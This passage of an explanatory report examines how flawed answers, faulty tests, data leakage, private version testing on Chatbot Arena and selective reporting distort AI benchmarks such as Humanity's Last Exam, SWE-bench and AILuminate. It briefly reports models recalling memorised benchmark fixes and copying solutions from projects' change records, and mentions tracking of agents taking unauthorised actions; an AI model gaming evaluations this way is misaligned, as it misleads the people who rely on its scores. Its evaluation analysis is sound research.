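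### What corrections did to the scores and the order

Zhai and colleagues compared eight models on the original and revised exams and reported text-only scores for seven of them in their results table. The last two columns below cover only the questions whose statement or answer the team changed.

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
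|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Each of the seven models gained about 8 to 12 points on the full exam, and their order stayed the same except that a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max broke. Those two have identical original scores in both columns, which may be a copying error. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

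The corrections raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 3.7 points more than Gemini 3 Pro's. Faulty questions could therefore put two such models in the wrong order if their true scores were less than 3.7 points apart, and developers often announce leads smaller than that.

The errors also made the models look more overconfident than they were. At launch, Phan and colleagues reported that models gave wrong answers with high confidence, and measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy at more than 70% for every model. On the changed questions, the corrections cut GPT-5.2's mismatch from 63% to 28%, because some of the confident answers that had been marked wrong were correct.

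Most models scored higher on the corrected questions than on the unchanged ones. GPT-5.2 answered about 40% of the unchanged questions and 52% of the corrected ones correctly, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 32% and 47%. This would be expected if many of the corrected questions had passed the filter because their recorded answers were wrong rather than because they were hard. One medical question, for example, described a patient with a paralysed eye-movement nerve. The recorded answer placed the damage in the reticular formation, and the experts corrected this to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. A model that answered "midbrain" during filtering would have been marked wrong.

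Other explanations are possible. The experts revised only questions they could settle, and these may be easier than average. They also consulted AI models' answers while revising, which could have pulled some of the new reference answers towards what models tend to say. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained no more than most of its rivals, so there's no sign that the company's involvement favoured it.

### Why the builders filtered, and how the scores rose

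Older tests no longer separated the best models, so Phan and colleagues kept questions that models failed. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. When two models both solve nearly everything, most questions can't show which is better, and the few wrong reference answers can affect the scores more than the real difference between the models. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on their exam are partly a result of its design.

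Removing only the questions that *every* filter model solved would have distorted the results less. Each filter model would have lost the same number of correct answers, so their order would have stayed the same. Wrong reference answers would still have become more common among the remaining questions, though less so than under the stricter rule. But the exam would have been easier, and its builders wanted one that would stay difficult for longer.

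The best score on the text-only questions rose from 13.4% at launch to 40.4% in early 2026, when Zhai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro. The same model scored 48.2% on their revised exam. Phan and colleagues had thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Later in 2026, Yeadon and colleagues collected solutions from three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 79 of the physics questions they had reviewed. The models reached the correct final answer 65% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with scores on the full exam, because Yeadon and colleagues had corrected 14 of the reference answers and removed ill-posed questions.

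Some of the early rise probably reflects the filter. In the example with models A and B, B scored 25 points higher than A without being any better overall. A new model can gain on the exam in the same way, just by making different mistakes from the six 2024 models used to select the questions. Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small gains when scores are near zero. Data leakage may also have raised scores, since the questions and answers have been public since launch. The *Nature* paper lists later models separately for this reason.

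Selecting questions that current models fail also has less effect as models change. Sung and colleagues compared four collections of questions written to be hard for models, using 9,347 human answers and ten models from 2020 to 2024. One collection, TrickMe, was the hardest for models relative to skilled people in 2020, but most of that gap had disappeared four years later. On two others, models had overtaken skilled people by 2022. The exam's builders plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, with new questions and corrections. If they choose the new questions by testing them on the latest models, the selection will put those models at a disadvantage. Reviewers will also have to check the questions those models fail more carefully as the models get better at solving sound ones.

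## Coding agents tested on a few well-known software projects

Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models failed, which let in questions whose listed answers were wrong. For SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, software developers did nearly the opposite and threw out tasks that looked unfair. Many faulty tasks still got through. They now make up a large share of the tasks that strong models fail, because those models have solved most of the sound ones.

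### How SWE-bench scores a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. Each task pairs a bug report or feature request with the change a human programmer made to resolve it. It includes only changes that the project accepted and that added or altered tests, which are short programs that check how the code behaves.

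An AI model gets the report and the project's code from before the change, and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. The fix counts as correct if it passes the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, as well as older tests that check whether anything else has broken. The tests therefore serve as the reference answer, and they will reject correct fixes if they are too strict or accept wrong ones if they are too lenient.

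Many of the tests are too strict because programmers wrote each one to check a particular change. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the tests require a warning message to match exact wording that the project's programmers chose in a discussion the model can't see.

### From 2,294 tasks to 500

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could act on their own, as part of its safety framework, but was concerned that unfair tasks made the models look less capable than they were. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task, and one serious objection was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix. In total, they removed 68.3%, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept as many of the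 longer tasks as it could and chose the rest at random to reach 500.

GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the increase may come from an easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the review had removed impossible tasks.

The review removed long tasks much more often than short ones. The developers estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, but only 45 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are that long. If OpenAI kept every long task that passed the review, about 12% of the long tasks passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) concludes that the benchmark mainly tests simple bug fixes with clear descriptions.

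Real requests are often less clear than benchmark tasks. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents, which are AI models equipped to edit and run code. In 88% of the requests, the developer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with only 7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and its successor, SWE-bench Pro. When the researchers rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The best model stayed first, but MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second. The models in second to fifth place had started within two points of each other, so the change in ranking is only weak evidence that clear descriptions favour some models.

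Django, a framework for building websites, supplies 46% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and five projects supply more than 80%. A model that is unusually good at Django code could therefore outrank one that is better on most other projects.

### Whether benchmark training helps on other Django tasks

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) used this concentration to test seven publicly available models that other teams had trained on records of agents resolving bug reports like those in SWE-bench. This training had raised the models' SWE-bench Verified scores by 13 to 33 points. If it had also improved their general programming ability, they should have done better on other work in the Django code.

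The researchers built three kinds of task from Django. The models had to write a missing method (a function belonging to a class of objects) from its description, complete a half-written method, or find and repair a method that the researchers had corrupted. The researchers used Django's own tests to check whether the code worked. They also used LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems.

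The seven models did better than their untrained versions in 10 of the 28 comparisons and worse in 18. The results for the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the four models built from it show how the order changed:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Write a method | Complete a method | Repair a method | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained version | 7.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% | 47.4% | 28.2% |
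| OpenHands LM | 37.2% | 66.6% | 48.8% | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| Skywork-SWE | 38.0% | 68.8% | 57.7% | 41.8% | 27.3% |
| SWE-agent-LM | 40.2% | 66.6% | 55.2% | 40.1% | 25.2% |
| R2EGym-Agent | 34.4% | 67.4% | 58.2% | 40.7% | 29.6% |

The untrained model came last on SWE-bench Verified but first at completing and repairing methods. The trained models improved slightly at writing whole methods, as did six of the seven in the full experiment. However, six of the seven got worse at repair, the task that seems closest to their training.

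The researchers ran each model only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, and two of the seven models sometimes lost credit for not following instructions. The models had been trained to use tools for searching and running code but had none in these tests, so they may have learned a skill that the tasks couldn't measure. The results are still good evidence against a broad improvement in programming. They are weaker evidence about the large commercial models, whose developers train them on a much wider range of work. Shibaev and colleagues accept that models far apart in ability usually keep the same ranking.

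### Wrong fixes that passed

In one SWE-bench task, a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn has to handle missing values in its inputs, x and y. The original test covers only the case where both inputs have missing values. An IBM coding agent wrote a fix that passed this test but stopped with an error when only one input had missing values.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched for such cases automatically. They gave GPT-4o the bug report, the original tests and an outline of the project's files. The model picked the files where new tests might belong, then particular functions and lines within them, and wrote the tests. The researchers then ran the new tests on the human fix and on the agents' fixes that had passed the original tests. When the human fix and an agent's fix gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests had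 missed something.

Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks. On the 26 Verified tasks, their new tests rejected 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed. They also repaired the program that reads the test results, which had often misread test names. That repair alone exposed more wrongly accepted fixes. Altogether they found 169 wrong fixes in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite.

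The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 18 of the 44 on the Lite leaderboard. The average agent lost only about three-quarters of a point on SWE-bench Verified, and no agent moved more than three lines in the published Lite list. But small corrections matter when scores are close. Amazon's agent had led SWE-bench Verified by 0.8 points, but it lost seven fixes while its nearest rival, devlo, lost three, which left the two tied at 53.6%.

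The method probably misses many wrong fixes, because it catches one only if GPT-4o writes a test that exposes it. It also can't examine tasks that no agent has solved. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a stricter check by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject working code for other reasons, such as poor style, so some of the rejected fixes may have solved the problem. The maintainers came from three projects, none of which was Django.

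### Correct fixes that failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the benchmark for the opposite fault. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the human fix that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description never mentioned, and the remaining 5.1% had other problems.

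In a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the bug report, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In a task from sympy, a mathematics library, the human programmer fixed three bugs at once. The tests check all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

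OpenAI also found data leakage. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires a Django setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly specify. While working on that task, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had perhaps added the setting around version 4.1, which was approximately right.

To see how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the human fix or specific wording from the description. GPT-5 could see the answers while asking its questions, but another model checked the strongest cases to make sure it hadn't revealed too much of the answers. OpenAI didn't publish the number of tasks each model remembered, so the effect on scores is uncertain, but it could be large compared with recent progress.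 Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen by 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in the previous six months.

Memory is especially useful on tasks with overly strict tests, because a model that remembers the human fix can supply a name or feature that others would have to guess. Such a task doesn't affect the ranking if every model fails it, but it gives a model that has seen the answer an advantage unrelated to programming skill.

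### Why faulty tasks pile up among the unsolved ones

Suppose that 50 of 500 tasks are faulty and no model can solve them. As models get better at the other 450, the faulty tasks make up more of what is left:

| Share of sound tasks solved | Score on all 500 | Sound tasks unsolved | Faulty tasks unsolved | Faulty share of unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 270 | 50 | 16% |
| 80% | 72% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
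| 96% | 86% | 18 | 50 | 74% |

The last column follows from the formula for wrong answers that pass the filter of Humanity's Last Exam. The formula applies here because an auditor who examines only a strong model's failures leaves out the tasks it solved, just as the exam's builders discarded the questions that models solved. The solved tasks do, however, stay in the coding benchmark.

The 59.4% figure therefore can't apply to all 500 tasks. If it did, 297 tasks would be faulty and only 203 sound, yet the best models were solving about 400. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4% of the 500 are faulty. It did not cover the other 362. Because o3 solved those tasks consistently, their tests are unlikely to reject every reasonable fix, but some may accept wrong ones.

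Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI selected its tasks differently, so its higher figure doesn't show that faults had accumulated since then. It also assigned at least six engineers to each task, and may also have caught faults that the earlier check missed.

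If the 82 tasks were unsolvable, a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same.

### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI had built it with harder tasks in four programming languages and made 731 of them public. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

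In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. Unlike the 59.4%, the resulting rates of 27.4% and 34.1% are shares of all the public tasks. Any faults among the 445 tasks that the filter passed would raise them. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of every task, in which 15–24% were judged unsolvable.

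The top score of 80.3% means the leading model solved about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound. The model must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken. Lenient tests can explain some of these passes, but the engineers named them as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. At least 36 of the passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests or a misleading description. Either the engineers were sometimes too severe, or the model guessed or already knew what the tests required. OpenAI had found some leakage in SWE-bench Pro in February, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly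 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI attributes the faults in both benchmarks to their use of reports and tests that people on software projects wrote for colleagues, who could ask questions when something was unclear. The tests check the change those colleagues agreed on and were not meant to recognise every valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. This would also let it keep the tasks private, although it would cost more than collecting tasks from GitHub.

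### The effect of the software around the model

A SWE-bench score also depends on the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model open files, run commands and submit a fix. GPT-4o's results allow a rough separation of the two effects:

| What changed | What stayed the same | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks: SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified | Scaffold (Agentless) | 16% to 33.2% |
| Scaffold: SWE-agent to Agentless | Tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 23% to 33.2% |

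The selection of tasks moved the score by about 17 points and the scaffold by about 10. Scaffolds still matter for newer models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model. Both figures are much larger than the average correction from UTBoost. The leaderboards that Yu and colleagues corrected rank combinations of model and scaffold, so a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a better model.

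One remedy is to run every model in the same scaffold. The SWE-bench website does this on a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard, where each model works through a minimal program that passes its commands to the computer. Epoch AI also uses a common scaffold for its standard comparisons, which cover the 484 tasks that run reliably on its machines. Its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", explains that Epoch deletes each project's later history so that models can't look up the human fix. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, its computing environment and its limits on how much text a model may process. Scores rose significantly, so results from before and after the upgrade aren't comparable even though the benchmark is the same.

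Testing every model with the same scaffold can still favour some models, because developers train their models to work with particular tools. DeepSeek reported that its R1-0528 model scored 57.6% with the Agentless scaffold, but the model scored only 33% in Epoch's earlier setup. Epoch recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code to measure what the best systems can do.

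## Which results are published: Chatbot Arena and developers' own benchmark lists

Even a sound benchmark can mislead if developers publish only their best results. On Chatbot Arena, a ranking of language models based on users' votes, a developer can test many versions of a model privately and release the one that scores best. Developers also choose which benchmarks to mention in their own announcements. Either choice can make a model look better than an equally good rival.

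### How votes become a rating

Researchers from UC Berkeley and a group called LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site uses these votes in place of reference answers.

Counting each model's wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength π and assumes that

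P(model i beats model j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j)

If model A is twice as strong as model B, and B is twice as strong as model C, then A should beat C 80% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead about 51%.

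The random error in a rating depends on the number of votes. IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news report on Arena's rankings for one week in October, gives margins of ±20 points for an OpenAI model with 911 votes on coding prompts and ±11 points for a DeepSeek model with 3,026 votes. If these are 95% intervals, the standard errors are about 10 and 5.6 points.

### The 27 private versions

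LMSYS (2024) published a policy that let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. The developer received the rating privately, and the model was then removed from the site. By its second anniversary, LMArena had run more than 300 such tests and evaluated more than 400 public models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used this option. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and others come from universities and a non-profit institute. The team combined records of about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private models, they also collected 5,800 matchups from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

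"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributes 27 private model versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. These counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong.

Meta's tests came just before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. An experimental version of one Llama 4 model, Maverick, ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the version Meta released for download was different. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters.

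### What publishing the best of N adds

Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions of a model. Each measured rating equals the true rating μ plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The highest of the N ratings is then, on average,

μ + c_N σ

where c_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. With a standard error of 10 points, the gain is:

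| Versions tested | c_N | Average gain from publishing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A developer whose ten versions all have a true rating of 1200 would publish a rating of about 1215. A rival that tests only one version, with a true rating of 1210, would usually rank lower. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, and testing 27 instead of 10 adds only about 5 points.

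The gain arises because the same votes determine both the winner and its score, as happened when researchers selected images for ImageNetV2. New votes solve the problem in both cases. If Arena discards the test votes and uses only new ones, the gain disappears. If it keeps the test votes and adds new ones, the 15-point gain shrinks to about 7.5 points when half the votes are new, and to 1.5 points when 90% are.

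In practice, versions of a model differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²), and the highest is on average c_N times that amount above the versions' mean. A share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is luck. With ten versions, τ = 20 and σ = 10, the winner scores about 34 points above the mean, and about 7 of those points are luck. If the winner were rated again on new votes, its lead would fall to about 27 points on average.

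The errors may not be independent either. Versions tested in the same weeks face similar prompts and opponents, so their scores may be too high or too low together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions gains about 11 points instead of 15.

Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from picking the best of several versions, but their paper gives two different results. The gain is about 100 points with 10 versions in a summary box, and about 50 points with 20 versions in the main text. Even a 50-point gain would require the versions' measured ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than random error produces after a few thousand votes. Differences in quality between the versions could account for the rest of the spread, but then much of the gain would come from picking a better model.

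In a test on Chatbot Arena, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. A developer can therefore gain a few places just by testing the same model twice and publishing the higher score. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Random error alone would seldom produce a gap that large, so the higher-scoring version was probably better at winning votes.

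### Unequal access to users' prompts

Private tests also give developers more of the prompts that Arena's users write. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

Developers of popular commercial models had two advantages. First, Chatbot Arena showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of matchups, while those from Reka, a small start-up, peaked at 3.3%. Second, developers who ran their own models saw every prompt sent to those models. Developers whose models ran on another company's servers often had to request the data from Arena, which shared only 20% of it.

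Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. This repetition is a mild form of data leakage, even though Arena has no fixed test set.

To measure how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on the same amount of data, varying only the share that came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

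| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The "gain of up to 112%" is a relative increase, from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26.4 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell slightly, so the Arena data didn't make the model better at everything.

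This is good evidence that training on Arena's prompts helps a model answer similar prompts. It is weaker evidence about Arena ratings, because the researchers didn't put the three copies on the site. ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data, especially when another AI model does the judging.

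### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the paper's main findings. Its strongest objection is to the size of the best-of-N gain. The operators point out that the simulated gain depended on a spread of ratings that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each added about 11 points, and the gain shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

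The formula above supports them. With the DeepSeek model's standard error of 5.6 points, the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions would gain about 13 points. That gain can still change a ranking, since only 13 points separated second place from tenth on the overall leaderboard in the same October 2026 report.

The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between versions, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. The second point is reasonable if the developer releases the version it tested, which Meta did not do at first with Llama 4. Arena also ranks versions only by users' votes, and users may prefer longer or friendlier answers to more accurate ones.

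The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, including image models, and that this was two to three times as many as it tested for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four private Cohere versions on the main leaderboard, all submitted for their study, and found no private tests by academic laboratories.

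The operators reject the charge of an "unstated policy" because their rules on private testing had been public since March 2024. But those rules don't mention testing many versions of one model at once, so developers could have known that private tests existed without realising that a competitor might run 27 of them.

Another dispute was largely about definitions. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. The revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which add up to nearly the operators' figure. The operators also objected that the paper had left out the margins of error for the two identical copies, and the revised version includes them. They dismissed the 112% gain as irrelevant to Arena because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge. They said the site shows the best models more often,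 whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

### What Arena has changed

In its reply, Arena promised to state openly that developers may test several versions, to mark retired models, and to label some ratings "provisional". The label would apply when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, applies a similar label, "preliminary", to every model tested privately before release. This label stays until there are "enough fresh votes", but the policy no longer specifies how many.

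Singh and colleagues had made five recommendations, and Arena has fully adopted only one:

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer sees private results |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | Several allowed, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of commercial and open models | No such rule |
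| Choose matchups that most reduce uncertainty | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Public list |

Developers can therefore still test many versions and publish the best. The "preliminary" label is a caution about the part of the gain that comes from luck, but it doesn't show how many versions the developer tried. Arena has also tightened its rules so that a developer who wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

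In July 2025 the site began giving less weight to matchups that occur often, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This should stop frequently shown models from having too much influence on the ratings, but it doesn't give developers equal access to prompts or make up for the votes a model misses after it is retired. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that left the site early in that period keeps a rating based mostly on English prompts. In their simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model before the mix of tasks changed also altered the order of the others.

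LMSYS relied entirely on gifts in 2024, but Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service now brings in $100 million a year. If developers on the leaderboard are among its customers, Arena has a financial reason to avoid rules they dislike, such as a requirement to publish every private score.

Arena has since moved into safety testing. According to its *Product Changelog*, it launched an Alignment Index in October 2026 that tracks, among other things, how often AI agents take unauthorised actions. If developers can privately test several versions on the index and release the one with the best result, the same best-of-N calculation applies.

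### Which benchmarks developers mention

Developers have even more freedom in their own announcements, where they can choose the benchmarks as well as the model version. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. None of the 231 benchmarks they found tested safety or bias, though developers often report such tests in more technical documents that the study left out.

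Most benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one model release. By the published breakdown, about 17 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of six or more developers. The most common was AIME 2025, a set of mathematics competition problems, which appeared in 46.8% of the releases analysed. Two randomly chosen models would therefore both report it only about 22% of the time (0.468²). For the fifteenth most common benchmark, which appeared in 16% of releases, the figure is under 3%. Readers who rely on announcements therefore often can't compare two models on a particular benchmark.

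Some of this variety is innocent, because the study covers systems that produce text, code, images, audio and video, and a benchmark for one may be useless for another. Baack and colleagues also didn't have the scores that developers chose not to highlight, so they couldn't measure how much the selection made each model look better.

Suppose two models are equally good on average across 20 benchmarks, but the gap between them varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 3 points. If each developer reports only the five benchmarks on which its model does best against the other, both can report an average lead of about 3.6 points.

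Rerunning those five benchmarks might not shrink either lead, because each lead could reflect a real strength, such as mathematics or coding. New votes can correct for luck in an Arena rating, but a reader of these benchmark lists would need the other 15 scores. Independent testers can provide those scores by running every model on the same list of benchmarks, as Epoch AI does on a smaller scale.

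Developers also sometimes write the tests they report. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had helped create and then used to promote its own model, more than half of them dating from 2025. Such a benchmark may be sound, but the developer both chose the items and decided whether to publish the score.

Developers seem willing to cite a benchmark with known errors. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam in the study came after FutureHouse criticized the exam's biology and chemistry answers. Developers also label the same benchmark differently. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements that mentioned it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under "reasoning" or as a test of agents, so two developers could claim to lead in different skills based on the same test.

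## AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark with hidden prompts

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium that began by benchmarking the speed of AI systems. Every system that takes the official test must answer the same 12,000 prompts, which developers don't see in advance. This gives developers less room to report only the benchmarks on which their models do well. Hiding the prompts also makes it harder to train for the test. But a system's grade still depends on which hazards and comparison models MLCommons chose, and on the errors its automated judges make.

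### The standard and its twelve hazards

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark. A working group open to anyone, mostly researchers and engineers, agreed on the design by consensus. The lead authors include employees of Meta and Google, whose models the benchmark grades. The group held no public comment period and wrote its guidelines in American English to fit US cultural norms.

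The standard covers twelve hazards in three groups:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- **Non-physical:** non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Contextual:** sexual content and specialised advice, which may be harmless in some settings.

For most of the crime categories, a response may describe the crime but must not enable, encourage or endorse it. Under the rule for specialised advice, judges check only whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice comes with a disclaimer, and ignore whether it is true. Correct advice therefore counts as a violation if it lacks a disclaimer. A response that gives a wrong drug dose can pass if it also tells the user to consult a doctor.

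The benchmark leaves out social bias, environmental harm, and harms that build up over a long conversation. It also leaves out expert attackers, who would get many more unsafe responses by adapting their prompts to a particular model.

The official prompt set has 1,000 prompts for each hazard, and the overall grade counts every violation equally. Suppose two models behave identically on ten hazards. On the other two, model A helps with 20 weapons prompts and omits the disclaimer from 300 pieces of advice, while model B helps with 200 weapons prompts and omits 50 disclaimers. B has 70 fewer violations and ranks higher overall, although many people would consider A safer. AILuminate also publishes a grade for each hazard, so readers could notice that the models fail on different hazards.

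### Prompts written to order

More than 25 organisations contacted MLCommons or expressed interest in writing prompts. MLCommons asked six for full proposals and hired three, each of which wrote about a third of the prompts. The suppliers had to write new prompts rather than collect existing ones, which models might already have seen in training. Using three suppliers limits the influence of any one supplier's style.

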